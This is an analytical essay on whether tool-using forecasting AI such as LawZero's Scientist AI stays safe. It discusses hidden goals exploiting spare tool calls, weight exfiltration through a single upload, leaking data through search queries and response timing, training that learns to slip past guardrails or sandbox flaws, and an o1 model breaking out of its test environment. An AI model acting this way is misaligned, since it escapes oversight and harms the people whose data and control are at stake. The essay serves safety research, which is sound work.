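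Planning could also turn a tool into an agent. Gwern quotes a passage in which Bostrom describes software that plans how to search for a solution to a user's problem before it starts searching. The plan might begin with acquiring more computers and removing anyone who could interrupt. *Tools want to become agents* describes a milder case, in which a tool has to find the plan that makes the best use of its owner's resources. The tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. A predictor doesn't write plans, but its users could ask it how likely each of several plans is to succeed. If the plan that puts the AI in charge is the most likely to work, an accurate predictor will give it the highest probability.

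### Goals that leave the loss unchanged

The calls in Gwern's argument all help the system to answer. Unconstrained calls don't, and they raise a different concern. Suppose a system has a goal of its own, such as spreading copies of the bridge drawings. On every question, it finds the policies that minimise its expected loss, then follows the one that best serves its goal. It always reports the posterior, so its expected loss is the same as that of a predictor with no such goal. If a forecast needs 30 calls and the developers allow 400, the system can use the other 370 for its goal.

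A loss on final answers cannot distinguish the two systems, even with more data and computing power, because both already minimize it. The safety argument by Bengio and colleagues relies on a unique best answer, so it applies to the reported answer but not to these tool calls.

Irrelevant tool calls may increase a real language model's loss, because calls and their results accumulate in a single text, where they take up space and could distract the model from the question. That would discourage hundreds of irrelevant calls, but a single call may be enough to cause a leak.

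The argument from ties shows that the loss cannot exclude a system with hidden goals, but it does not show that training would produce one. Many policies share the same minimum loss, including one that makes no unnecessary calls, one that makes them at random, and one that uses them to warn the developers about security flaws. The loss gives no reason to expect a system with hidden goals over any of these. A goal that affects only unconstrained calls receives no credit on average, so a final-answer loss tends neither to build up such a goal nor to remove one that the original language model already had.

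Hidden goals, if they arise, must therefore come from somewhere else. One possible source is the text that language models learn from, which is full of characters who have goals and sometimes conceal them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, offers another, arguing that AIs become more driven and behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The model was working on its assigned task, so this case is better evidence of resourcefulness than of a private goal. It supports the worry about informative calls with side effects more than the worry about ties.

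### Critics of Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) draws a sharp line between agents and other systems. It describes a chess-playing AI as goal-directed, because it prefers winning to losing, and a classifier trained on log likelihood as not goal-directed. A critic on an AI safety forum objected that it would be easy to train a classifier that rates chess moves by quality. Someone who played its top-rated move each turn would have a chess player, even though the model would be unchanged and people would only be calling its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications".

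Another participant thought that this argument proved too much. In their view, powerful agents are worrying because they choose outputs to produce a certain outcome even when people try to prevent it, so their outputs have to depend on how people will respond. An oracle chooses its outputs by a standard such as truth, which doesn't depend on the response. For example, the chess classifier gives a move the same rating whether or not anyone will play it. This participant placed training methods on a spectrum, from training a system on a company's share price over years of rapid action to training it on a score that depends directly on its output.

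A predictor with tools isn't at the safe end of that spectrum, because it may take hundreds of actions before it answers, and training reinforces those actions according to how the answer scores. FutureWorld's predictor takes some of its actions on the live internet. Someone in the same discussion also raised a problem with the spectrum as a whole. If less agentic training methods need more computing power to reach a given level of ability, and more computing power itself makes agency more likely, then the safer-looking method could lose some or all of its advantage. Nobody in the discussion had a way to measure the net effect.

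A later forum post argued that Scientist AI would fall short as a scientist because science needs active information gathering. It pointed out that correlations alone do not reveal causes. Suppose that 20% of bridges with a certain coating corrode, compared with 60% of those without it. The coating may prevent corrosion, or owners may tend to coat bridges in dry places, where steel lasts longer anyway. The chance that a particular coated bridge will corrode is 0.2 on either explanation, so a predictor can give that answer without running an experiment. But if the owner coated a bare bridge, its chance of corrosion would fall from 0.6 to 0.2 on the first explanation and stay at 0.6 on the second. An experiment that assigned the coating at random would show which explanation is right.

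One commenter objected that causal assumptions are often easy to obtain, since causes usually precede effects and people are usually right about what causes what. The author answered that a system relying on these assumptions would only be indexing human knowledge. But even when an experiment is needed, the predictor doesn't have to run it. It could read a published trial of the coating or, as Karnofsky suggested, recommend that someone conduct one. This is slower, and the post's author expects rivals that let their AIs explore freely to stay ahead. The coating example therefore shows that somebody has to intervene in the world, but the case for letting the predictor do it rests on speed and convenience.

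### Where control sits

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) sorts AI systems by where control over their actions lies, without first settling what an agent is. This control includes setting permissions, keeping memory, deciding when to stop and recovering from errors. In "bounded services", people and institutions keep these functions, and the AI supplies forecasts, plans or checks. The paper puts Scientist AI in this group. In "Cartesian agents", the common design today, a learned model writes tool calls as text and an engineered program decides how to execute them. The name alludes to Descartes's division between mind and body. "Integrated agents" learn to handle most of the control functions themselves.

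AlphaBet fits the description of a Cartesian agent. Its developers fixed the archive, the cut-off date and the set of tools, while the trained model chooses what to search for and when to stop reading. The paper also describes how reinforcement learning on multi-step tool use moves the choice of tool, the decision to stop and the response to errors from the surrounding program into the learned model. Training alone could therefore turn a predictor that began as a bounded service into an agent, without any change to its tools or permissions.

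The paper predicts that this drift will continue unless developers deliberately resist it, but it presents a framework and reports no experiments. It also says that bounded services carry some risk, since a system that cannot act can still influence people through its recommendations.

### Does choosing calls well require goals about the world?

The engineer's halving procedure shows that a system can choose well without worrying goals. It picks each load based on the previous result and needs about a hundredth of the runs, yet its rule fits on one line. A commenter in *Superintelligence 16*, a reading-group discussion of Bostrom's chapter on tools, proposed defining the goal of a process as the set of world states that it tends to push the world towards. By that definition, Google Maps has the goal of putting the right pixels on the user's screen, but this goal does not distinguish between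 world states that differ in other ways. The halving procedure's goal is similarly limited, and does not include whether the bridge stands.

A more general predictor would estimate how much each available call lowers its expected loss, which it could do in two ways. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.5 and the predictor can choose between two calls. One consults a source that is right 90% of the time. The other raises the event's probability to 0.9 and returns no other information. A predictor that counts every effect of its calls values both at 0.368, the amount by which either would cut its expected log loss. A predictor that holds the event's probability at 0.5 and counts only what it would learn values the source at 0.368 and the second call at zero. Both predictors would research the question equally well, but only the one that counts every effect has a reason to influence the event.

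A predictor can therefore choose informative tool calls well without preferring a particular outcome, and Bengio and colleagues also hold that tool calls can serve prediction alone. But a loss on final answers doesn't reliably produce a predictor that chooses calls only for the information they provide, because such a loss also rewards influencing outcomes that aren't yet settled.

Even a predictor that never steers may have aims about the world. To use the members' database, it has to create an account under a false name, confirm an address, log in and search. Only the search returns information about the question. The earlier steps help by changing the predictor's situation, so a predictor that plans them is aiming at a state of the world, having an account, as a means to an answer. Long investigations involve many such aims, such as getting access, storage or computing time, which Bostrom's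 machine takes to an extreme. A predictor can drop each aim as soon as it has reported its probability, but the account and anything else it acquired will still exist.

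## The Scientist AI view that tool calls can serve prediction alone

Bengio and his colleagues at LawZero accept that accurate prediction may require searches, simulations and experiments, and that something has to choose them, but they don't want the predictor to make that choice. In their design, the predictor only assigns probabilities, while ordinary program code runs the tools and decides what to release, under rules that people can read and audit.

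### Limited affordances

Bengio and his co-authors outlined the idea in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* in February 2025 and have since made it more formal. In a March 2026 overview, Fornasiere and colleagues argue that removing any one of the three ingredients of agency (intelligence, affordances and goals) greatly reduces the danger. A very intelligent system with goals cannot affect the world if it has no affordances, and a system with many affordances has no reason to use them toward any particular end if it has no goals. LawZero wants to limit both affordances and goals while making the system as intelligent as possible.

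The Scientist AI would therefore not look for evidence. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine two theories that fit all past observations equally well. A human scientist would want an experiment to tell them apart, but the Scientist AI would average their predictions. If one theory gives a bridge a 0.9 chance of failing and the other gives it 0.1, the Scientist AI would answer 0.5. A final-answer loss, by contrast, would reward a predictor for using any tool that could show which theory was right.

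Adding tools weakens the argument that a predictor is safe because its affordances are limited. A system with a code interpreter and a network connection can do a great deal, so its safety has to depend on its having no goals and on the process that selects its tool calls.

### A function with one best answer

In the formal version, the predictor Q is a function that takes a context x and a statement y and returns Q(y | x), a number between 0 and 1. Its target is Pₙ(y | x), the posterior given a prior and a fixed dataset of n records. The training objective J reaches zero only when the whole function equals this posterior, so a predictor that matches it on statements about bridges but gives slanted answers about elections has not reached the minimum.

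The predictor is also stateless, meaning that its answer depends only on the current query. It keeps no memory between queries, which makes it harder to pursue a plan across many of them. Tools could undo this protection. If the predictor could save a file while answering one query and open it while answering another, the file would serve as its memory, as would an account left open on an outside website. To keep the system stateless, the developers would have to erase everything a call writes or prevent later queries from reading it.

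Before training, LawZero would convert every record into one of two forms, a process it calls contextualization. It would record direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems as facts, and anything else as a statement made by a particular source. If an inspector wrote that a bearing was cracked, the dataset would record only that the inspector wrote this, and the predictor would estimate how likely the crack was. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give some protection against prompt injection, in which a document contains instructions aimed at the AI reading it. The predictor would receive the words "ignore previous instructions" only as something somebody wrote. Bengio and colleagues leave a fuller study of such attacks to future work.

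### Training that takes no account of consequences

LawZero uses the example of a footballer to illustrate the danger of rewarding a forecaster for accuracy. The footballer plays for Brazil in the World Cup and also has to predict the result. He can make an accurate forecast by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly.

In a 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio raised the same worry about older proposals for oracles. He said a system trained to predict well in the future might lie now to get more computing power, or try to make the world simpler and so easier to predict. He proposes instead to train the predictor only to explain existing data.

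Consequence-invariant training keeps the effects of a predictor's answers out of the objective, the rule for updating the network and the rule for choosing which saved version to keep. The predictor may still learn to forecast consequences. For example, if someone asks what publishing a forecast of a bank run would do, training can penalise the predictor for a wrong answer but not for any bank run that follows. Developers may later include what happened as ordinary records in the dataset for a new training run.

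Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition of a predictor with no preferences about the future. Such a predictor, called consequence-invariant, gives the same answers before and after any relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the prior probabilities.

In the paper's example, a value moves one step left or right along a line at each moment. It moves right with whatever probability the predictor announced, as long as that lies between 1/4 and 3/4. Any forecast in this range is self-fulfilling, so accuracy does not determine which one to give. Swapping left and right is one of the permitted relabellings, so a consequence-invariant predictor that announces 0.7 for a step right at position −3 must announce 0.3 for a step right at position 3. This rules out steering the value to position 5, which would take a push to the right at both positions,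 but not steering it towards 0, because pushing right at −3 and left at 3 is symmetrical.

The authors prove that the posterior itself meets the definition, but they concede that it is hard to test whether a training process does. Their requirement also covers only the effects of deploying answers. A tool call takes effect before there is an answer to deploy, so tools need their own rules.

### The Explainer and the scaffold

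The predictor can answer a query directly or with the help of a second trained model, the Explainer, which generates intermediate statements that might be relevant to the question. For the bridge question, the Explainer might generate the statement that the bearings are corroded. Suppose the predictor assigns this statement a probability of 0.3, and assigns failure a probability of 0.8 if the bearings are corroded and 0.1 if they aren't. The combined probability of failure is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. When there are many possible statements, the system samples a few sets of them and averages the results.

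The Explainer proposes statements and the predictor evaluates whether each one is true, so Fornasiere and colleagues do not hold the Explainer to the same safety standard as the predictor. They compare the arrangement to proof systems in which a limited but trusted verifier checks the work of a powerful, untrusted prover. A misleading statement does no harm if the verifier rejects it. The comparison applies to tool calls only if something checks each call before it runs, because a call such as an upload has side effects even if its result is later rejected.

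The scaffold is the program code around the predictor. It calls the predictor and other tools, and it must make its own choices by explicit, audited criteria. Before releasing an answer, it asks the predictor how much the release would increase the risk of H, a harmful event that the designers have specified:

increase in risk = logit Q(H | release the answer) − logit Q(H | withhold it)

Here logit p is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and the scaffold treats a negative result as zero. If the increase reaches a threshold α, the scaffold returns "noprediction" instead of the number.

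In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor assigns a 55% chance to success and a 30% chance to harm if this answer is released. If the risk without the answer were 1%, releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm from −4.60 to −0.85, an increase of 3.75, and any sensible threshold would block the answer.

The scaffold also handles forecasts that influence their own outcomes. A published probability of a bank run might prove correct whether it was 0.1 or 0.8. The scaffold queries the predictor about what would happen after each possible announcement and searches for a forecast that would stay correct once people heard it. If several qualify, it may choose the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. The scaffold makes this choice about outcomes in code that an auditor can read, rather than in the predictor's weights.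 Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a system built this way may be an agent even though its predictor is not.

### What the paper allows tools to do

Appendix C.1 answers the objection that a competitive AI has to run experiments, gather information and adapt as it goes, often through loops that look like planning. The authors reply that the scaffold, or a person, can do the acting while the predictor stays free of goals. They allow tool use on three conditions:

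- It reduces the approximation error on the current query.
- Its results enter the predictor only as conditioning information, that is, as part of the context x.
- It does not train the predictor to steer the world through its calls.

Documents that a tool brings in must be contextualized before they reach the predictor. The dataset already contains records of past tool use, so the predictor can learn what a tool is likely to return. If a learned component selects the calls, it should be judged by how much they improve J, not by their effect on the world.

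The appendix is short and says that the design of tool-using agents is outside the paper's scope. It also warns that training the predictor itself through its own interactions, with feedback from downstream results, would bring back the pressures the approach is meant to exclude. It does not apply its conditions to particular tool calls, and doing so exposes some gaps.

If the scaffold enforces a rule that tool calls must reduce the error on the current query, that rule constrains them more than a loss on final answers does. It forbids sending the stray message to an outside server, which doesn't help with any query, and collecting computers for use on later questions. The rule also suits tools that only compute, since these bring the predictor closer to a fixed target.

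Searches fit less well because they change the target, which is the posterior. Suppose the posterior for a bridge is 0.2, and an inspection report on a sister bridge raises it to 0.6. Measured against the original posterior, the new answer has a squared error of 0.16, so the search counts as making the answer worse. Yet the Scientist AI proposal is clearly meant to allow searches, since it mentions database lookups and imported documents. The natural fix is to measure both answers against the new posterior, so that the search cuts the error from 0.16 to zero. But this also gives credit for steering. If a call makes an event more likely, raising its probability from 0.5 to 0.9, updating the answer to match cuts the error by the same 0.16.

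A call can also return a useful result and have a harmful side effect. For example, a search that returns the inspection report but also uploads the bridge drawings still reduces the error on the query.

The condition that tool outputs enter only as conditioning information restricts what a tool returns. It stops the output from altering the predictor's weights, and contextualization stops the output from acting as an instruction. The condition doesn't restrict what the predictor sends, so a message that returns nothing satisfies it automatically.

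The predictor also needs information about how the calls were chosen. Suppose the bridge simulation is partly random, and each run on a sound design has an independent 2.5% chance of a false flag. A component runs it 40 times and passes on only one run, which produced a flag. Given that run alone, the predictor answers 0.9. But a sound design would produce at least one flag in 40 runs about 64% of the time, so the right answer is about 0.28, even if every faulty design gets flagged. The predictor's answer is wrong even though every statement it received was true. Scoring the component on final accuracy would discourage this selective reporting over many questions, and passing on the full record of calls would prevent it.

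Developers can meet the condition of not training the predictor to steer outcomes by using questions whose outcomes are already settled, as AlphaBet does, even if the predictor learns from its own searches. Training on open questions, as FutureWorld does, would violate this condition if the predictor's tools could influence the answers. Neither kind of question discourages side effects that don't change the outcome.

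A component that selects tool calls by counting an improvement in J as success has both problems of a final-answer loss. It does not distinguish between two calls that improve J equally, even if only one of them leaks a file, and it would learn to register for the members' database under a false name.

The unique minimum of J does not determine which tool calls are made, because their results enter as part of the context x, and the function Q does not select its context. Having another component select the tool calls protects the predictor's honesty, but that component is then in much the same position as any tool-using forecaster trained on its results.

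### Harm that takes a single call

The main safety result, Theorem 5.26, also concerns answers. It calls a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, after the scaffold's harm check, would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set amount over the whole deployment. The comparison is with a system that always abstains. The theorem groups predictors into bands with nearly equal values of J and uses two quantities. R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts. C is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction within a band. The bound is then

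probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The proof is that at most a fraction C × R of the predictors in each band are dangerous, so the same limit holds for all the bands together. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The authors cannot compute either quantity directly, so the case for a low probability depends on their reasons for thinking that both are small.

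The 2026 paper argues that C should be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards dangerous predictors, and that R should be small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In an earlier talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio similarly argued that agentic predictors occupy an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors. The 2026 paper gives the example of a chatbot that harms 100 users over 100 critical exchanges each. The predictor guarding it would have to misjudge all 10,000 exchanges as safe. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all. The paper stresses that these figures are illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

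The same arithmetic is much less reassuring for a harm that takes one tool call. If a single misjudged upload is enough to leak the drawings, the fraction of dangerous predictors is 1%. If any of 30 calls could cause the leak, the fraction rises to about 26%, because the harm now needs only one error instead of all 30.

Bengio and colleagues also mean to cover harms that require one very large error. Suppose the true risk of a call is 0.9 and the predictor reports 0.001. The squared error is about 0.81, but J averages over an enormous number of queries. If this query carries a millionth of the weight, the error adds less than a millionth to J, so a predictor that makes this one error could fall in almost the same band as one that doesn't. Requiring training to give substantial weight to safety questions helps with those questions as a group, but not necessarily with each one.

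One of the listed harms is escape from human oversight, for instance by copying the system's weights to an external server. A predictor that could only answer questions would probably need to mislead people many times to bring that about, while one with an upload tool might need only one call. The theorem's baseline treats withholding an answer as inaction, but if the system uploaded its weights while forming its answer, returning "noprediction" afterwards would not remove the copy.

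### Checking calls before they run

The scaffold could apply its harm check to each call before running it, since the check is meant to apply to candidate actions in general, not only to releasing answers. The check would estimate how much running the call would raise the risk of H, compared with not running it. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an agentic scaffold might propose deploying a software patch. For that case, the paper combines the predictor's forecasts with independent verification and operational controls.

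This reply is strong because it turns the choice of call into a question with one best answer. "Would this call leak the drawings?" has a posterior probability like any other question, and J penalises a predictor for getting that probability wrong. The safety of the calls then depends on how accurate those forecasts are.

To forecast a call's effects, the predictor has to know what the call will do. This is easy for a search with a fixed address, but harder for a program that reads a web page and sends data to an address given there, because the address is not in the program's text. Bengio expects the system to estimate how reliable each of its answers is, so the scaffold could reject calls whose effects are too uncertain, though it would also reject some harmless ones.

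The check also works only if the designers included the relevant harm in H. If H covers leaks and damage but not deception, the false registration passes. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of H a very difficult normative question and do not try to settle it.

Small risks can also add up. Suppose the scaffold allows any call that raises the log-odds of a disaster by less than 0.1, and the disaster starts with a probability of one in a million. If the effects add, 100 calls just under the threshold multiply the odds by about 22,000, which brings the probability to roughly 2%. For released answers, the Scientist AI proposal is to limit this accumulation by dividing a total risk budget among them. If 400 tool calls share a budget of 0.1, each may raise the log-odds by only 0.00025, so the predictor would have to detect a 0.025% change in the odds.

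Training the call selector also creates a problem. Calls that the check blocks get no reward because they cannot improve the forecast, but harmful calls that it wrongly approves get as much reward as safe ones. Over many questions, training would favour useful calls that the check fails to recognise as harmful. In the interview, Bengio described the same failure in agents generally. He said a capable policy trained separately from its guardrail could find the cases the guardrail gets wrong, much as jailbreaks do with present models, especially if the policy was trained with data on what the guardrail rejected.

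Developers could make the check's job easier by removing dangerous tools altogether, for example with sandboxes and read-only access.

### Building an agent from the predictor

Bengio proposes to solve the problem of the separately trained policy by using one neural network as both policy and guardrail. The policy part would estimate which actions to take, and the guardrail part would estimate the probability of harm. Developers would control the training of both, and could avoid optimising the policy where the guardrail is uncertain. He told Wiblin that he had been working on this more recently, and that his earlier presentations had overemphasised that the predictor was non-agentic. LawZero plans to start with a predictor that guards other companies' agents, and then build its own agent.

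The simplest version needs no separate policy. The scaffold queries the predictor for the probability that each available action will achieve the user's goal and a safety goal, then uses those probabilities to choose an action. Bengio now presents this as the way to build an agent, though Wiblin pointed out that critics had once treated it as a weakness of the plan because it makes an oracle so easy to turn into an agent.

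He gave a similar answer to the objection, also made in *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, that a passive system will do worse science. He said that finding the best prediction from the available information is a separate problem from finding the experiment that would add most to that information. A good predictor can help with the second problem by estimating each experiment's information gain, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty, or equivalently the expected drop in log loss. The guardrail would then exclude experiments that could hurt people.

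This would also let the scaffold choose tool calls without training a selector on the results. Several of the gaps in Appendix C.1 would then be easier to close, although neither Bengio nor the paper works out how. The scaffold could detect steering by comparing the predicted probability of the event with and without the call, since a call that only provides information doesn't change that probability on average. It could also settle ties by choosing the call with the lowest predicted risk, as it may already do with self-fulfilling forecasts. Choosing between calls that provide different amounts of information is harder. The members' database gives more information than the public archive, so someone would have to decide how much extra information justifies a false registration and write that into the code.

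A predictor may also lack practical skill. If it has never used a website, for example, it may not know what the buttons do. Bengio would train it on recorded trajectories, which show what an agent did and what happened next. These could come from any agent, so the predictor would learn the effects of actions without being rewarded for its own.

Bengio said that the same mathematical guarantee applies to the predictor and the agent, giving each an exponentially small chance of achieving a "challenging and harmful" goal. He explained that a randomly initialised network would reach such a goal only by incredible luck. Some harmful tool calls are not challenging in this sense. If a scaffold offers 50 valid calls and one of them deletes a shared file, a network choosing at random will delete the file 2% of the time.

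The interview took place on 16 April 2026, according to Wiblin's summary, before LawZero released its safety case for the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced the safety case on 2 July, and the version dated 14 July still lists safety cases for agentic scaffolds as future work. LawZero now has more money for the engineering than in the spring, when Bengio put its philanthropic funding at about US$35 million. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that by September it had received C$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany.

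Bengio described two kinds of future experiments. One would train models with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. The other would fine-tune a larger existing model with the Scientist AI objective, which is cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantee. Fine-tuning might also preserve any of the existing model's tool-use habits that don't affect accuracy. Both experiments would measure honesty and capability, and a model could do well on both measures while sending messages that were unnecessary for its forecasts.

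## The view that only harmless tools should be available

A simpler remedy is to limit what the predictor can reach, without changing the loss or the predictor. If the machine that runs the bridge simulation has no network connection, the predictor can't send a message to an outside server, so it no longer matters that sending one wouldn't affect the loss. It also works for useful calls with harmful side effects. Training can't reinforce a false registration at the members' database if the predictor can only read the public archive.

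Developers who provide only harmless tools don't need to know whether the predictor has hidden goals, or to list possible harms as the scaffold's harm check requires. But they need a precise definition of a harmless call, because a call that writes nothing can still delay an answer or leave an entry in someone's log.

### When a call has no outside effect

Computer security has a definition that fits. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, described a computer as a machine that changes state whenever a user gives a command, and that shows each user some output. One group of users is noninterfering with another if the second group sees the same outputs whether or not the first group gave its commands. For a predictor, let w be any sequence of commands, some from the predictor and some from outsiders, and let purge(w) be the same sequence without the predictor's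 commands. The condition is then

what outsiders see after w = what outsiders see after purge(w), for every w

"Outsiders" has to cover everything beyond the current query, including the record the trainer uses for scoring and the predictor's own later queries. Information may still flow in to the predictor. Goguen and Meseguer call a group "invisible" if it is noninterfering with everyone else, because its members can see without being seen. A predictor that reads a private copy of an archive can be invisible in this sense, but one that sends a stray message to an outside server is not, because deleting the message would remove an entry from the server's log.

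A list of forbidden calls would miss some leaks, though it would be easier to write. Suppose a predictor searches the web for "bearing repair methods" only when the confidential drawings show a crack. The request looks harmless, but it reveals the crack to the search company. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* explains in its introduction that outlawing certain behaviours is not enough to capture a security property. The noninterference condition catches the leak because it compares whole runs, with and without the search.

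Developers cannot compare every pair of runs. With ten possible calls and Forecast-Dojo's limit of 400 steps, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ full-length trajectories. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gives a version of a theorem by Goguen and Meseguer that reduces the task to checks on single commands. Developers first define when two states of the machine look alike to outsiders, and then check that:

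- states that look alike give outsiders the same output
- no predictor call changes how the state looks to outsiders
- two states that look alike still do so after the same command

If all three hold, a proof by induction extends the guarantee to sequences of any length.

Taken literally, the condition also forbids the predictor from answering, since the user sees the answer. It needs an exception for one channel. Rushby's main example of such an exception is an encryption device, in which messages may pass from the plaintext side to the network only through the encryption unit or a bypass for addresses. He reports that the 1982 paper handled exceptions incorrectly, and credits Haigh and Young with the first satisfactory definition. In their version, whether a command may affect an outsider depends on what follows it. A predictor's tool call could therefore affect outsiders only if the system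 later released an answer. Rushby treats specifying what the permitted channel may do as a separate problem, so the definition does not specify what an answer may contain.

Purdue University's lecture slides *Noninterference* call the definition elegant but warn that it may be difficult to apply to real systems. One reason is that the model assumes people learn about the machine only through its listed outputs. Real machines also draw power and slow down under load, and the guarantee covers these effects only if the model includes them.

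### Oracles and containers

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analysed and criticised several methods of controlling an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. It concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Restricting a predictor's tools makes it more like an oracle, so this conclusion applies to it too.

In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) sorted engineering measures into three levels by how much they would hinder developers. Light containment consists of convenient measures such as firewalls and software sandboxes. Medium containment adds modest burdens, for example by preventing the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. Heavy containment requires strong theoretical reasons to believe that even a superintelligent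 system could not escape. One heavy measure would limit the system to a few yes/no answers and shuffle them before anyone read them.

Babcock and colleagues expected competing developers to refuse heavy containment because it would make them fall behind. They wanted tripwires that shut the system down when they detect an anomaly, such as code running where it shouldn't. They saw containment as a way to test AI systems that might be unsafe while researchers developed better safety methods, not as a long-term solution.

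Their threat model is an AI that may be smarter than the people containing it and wants to escape. A forecasting system might be much less hostile. Bengio and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier work on oracles, which tried to contain a finished superintelligence. They would instead train the predictor inside the box, so that it is unlikely to develop preferences at all.

But training can teach a predictor to exploit flaws in its sandbox, as it can teach it to get around the scaffold's harm check, even if the predictor has no goal of escaping. If a call reached a live news site through a flaw, training would reinforce it because it improves the forecast. Training wouldn't reinforce the use of a flaw that only lets information out, since that doesn't improve the forecast. Developers should therefore expect the predictor to learn to use gaps that let useful evidence in, and those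 gaps usually let requests out as well.

### Six kinds of tool

The tools in the table run roughly from the least risky to the most.

| Tool | What can still leave the query | Restriction that would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator | How long the answer took | Release every answer after the same delay |
| Sandboxed code | Use of time and memory, leftover files, anything that a flaw lets out | No network, fixed allowances, a clean machine for each query |
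| Frozen copy of a database | A record of lookups, if someone else hosts the copy | A read-only copy on the isolated machine |
| Live web search | The text and timing of each request | Requests fixed before the predictor starts, or a frozen copy instead |
| Another model | The text sent to it, and the effects of its own tools | A local model with no outside tools and no memory |
| Write access | The change itself | No write access, or a scratch copy that the system discards |

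Even the calculator doesn't meet the condition automatically. *Non-Interference*, a University of Texas at Austin lecture, defines interfering as doing something with a visible effect, which includes altering a system attribute as well as writing to a file. Response time is visible to the user, so if an answer could arrive at any of 64 distinguishable moments, its timing could carry up to six bits of information. Returning every answer after the same delay, long enough for the slowest permitted calculation, reduces this to zero. Many developers would reasonably tolerate six bits, but they should do so knowingly.

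A code interpreter can attempt anything its machine allows, so its safety depends on the boundary around it. Limits on time and memory stop a predictor from gathering ever more computing power the way Bostrom's machine did. If the system also reserves the full time and memory for every query, other users of the same hardware can't tell how much the predictor needed.

The boundary itself may have flaws. Babcock and colleagues found that every major virtualisation and sandboxing product they examined had critical vulnerabilities discovered in the previous two years. They therefore recommend layering different types of isolation, such as physical isolation, operating-system sandboxes and virtual machines, because products of the same type tend to share weaknesses. If three layers each have an independent 1% chance of failing, all three fail one time in a million. Adding a one-in-a-thousand chance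 of a flaw that defeats all three at once makes the combined risk about a thousand times higher. Babcock and colleagues also point out that unplugging the network does not protect tests, monitoring systems or hardware from tampering. The record used for scoring should therefore be kept on a separate machine.

Reading a frozen copy contacts nobody, changes no source and cannot influence the outcome. An archive like AlphaBet's would also keep the predictor's searches private if developers kept it on an isolated machine. If they update it by adding pages the predictor asked for, its requests still reach the outside world, only later. Copying the same list of sites every night, whatever the predictor looked up that day, avoids this. The predictor will still miss an inspection report published this morning, which may make it somewhat less accurate.

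Live search does not qualify as a harmless tool while the predictor writes its own requests. Even a search made only to help with a prediction, such as one for a named bridge and "cracked bearings", may reveal a defect that the owner has not announced. A request of 100 characters, using only letters and spaces, can carry about 475 bits of information. If the predictor must choose from a list of 1,024 approved requests, each search carries at most 10 bits, but 30 searches can still carry 300.

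Ordinary code could close this gap by deriving the requests from the user's question, collecting the results and disconnecting before the predictor starts. The search company would still learn roughly what the user had asked, but nothing it saw would depend on the predictor's choices. The predictor could not run follow-up searches, for example to look up a sister bridge mentioned in the first results.

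Once developers make an exception for live search, they can no longer judge each tool separately. Confidential drawings are safe with a predictor that has only a calculator, and a live search gives away little if the predictor has seen nothing confidential, but a predictor that has both the drawings and live search can leak the drawings.

Asking another model for help can do more than return information, depending on what the second model can do. If it has a browser or an email account, the predictor can cause it to run searches and send messages without making those calls itself. A permission system that examines only the predictor's own calls would miss these. The noninterference test detects them as long as developers treat the second model as part of the machine and not as an independent user. Deleting the predictor's request then also deletes everything the second model did because of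 it, which changes what outsiders see.

The simplest restriction is to give the second model no tool that the predictor lacks. But if the second model keeps a record of requests, or its supplier trains it on them, information from the bridge query could still appear in an answer to someone else. Using a local copy with fixed weights and restarting it for every query avoids this.

Write access lets a predictor change things, so it fails the condition unless the changes have no effect outside the query. For example, a predictor can safely edit a spreadsheet to test an assumption if it works on a copy that the system then discards. Developers should enforce this through the machine's permissions, since labeling a tool read-only doesn't stop it from making changes. People would have to install sensors and run trials of bridge coatings themselves, because a predictor under this restriction couldn't.

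### An agent in a sealed room

Noninterference stops effects from getting out. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a design, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), that lets them out only after they can no longer influence the reward the system is trying to maximise. BoMAI is an agent trained by reward, and its computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1.

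The agent works in episodes and chooses its actions to maximise only the current episode's reward. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn a reward of 0. A plan to gain power in the outside world can only take effect after the operator leaves, when the episode's rewards are already final.

Cohen and colleagues point out that this is not yet a proof, because the agent acts on what it believes about the world. It might believe that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory finally holds. It could then try to trick the operator into starting, after leaving, a process that changes the number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this belief fits all past experience as well as the correct one does.

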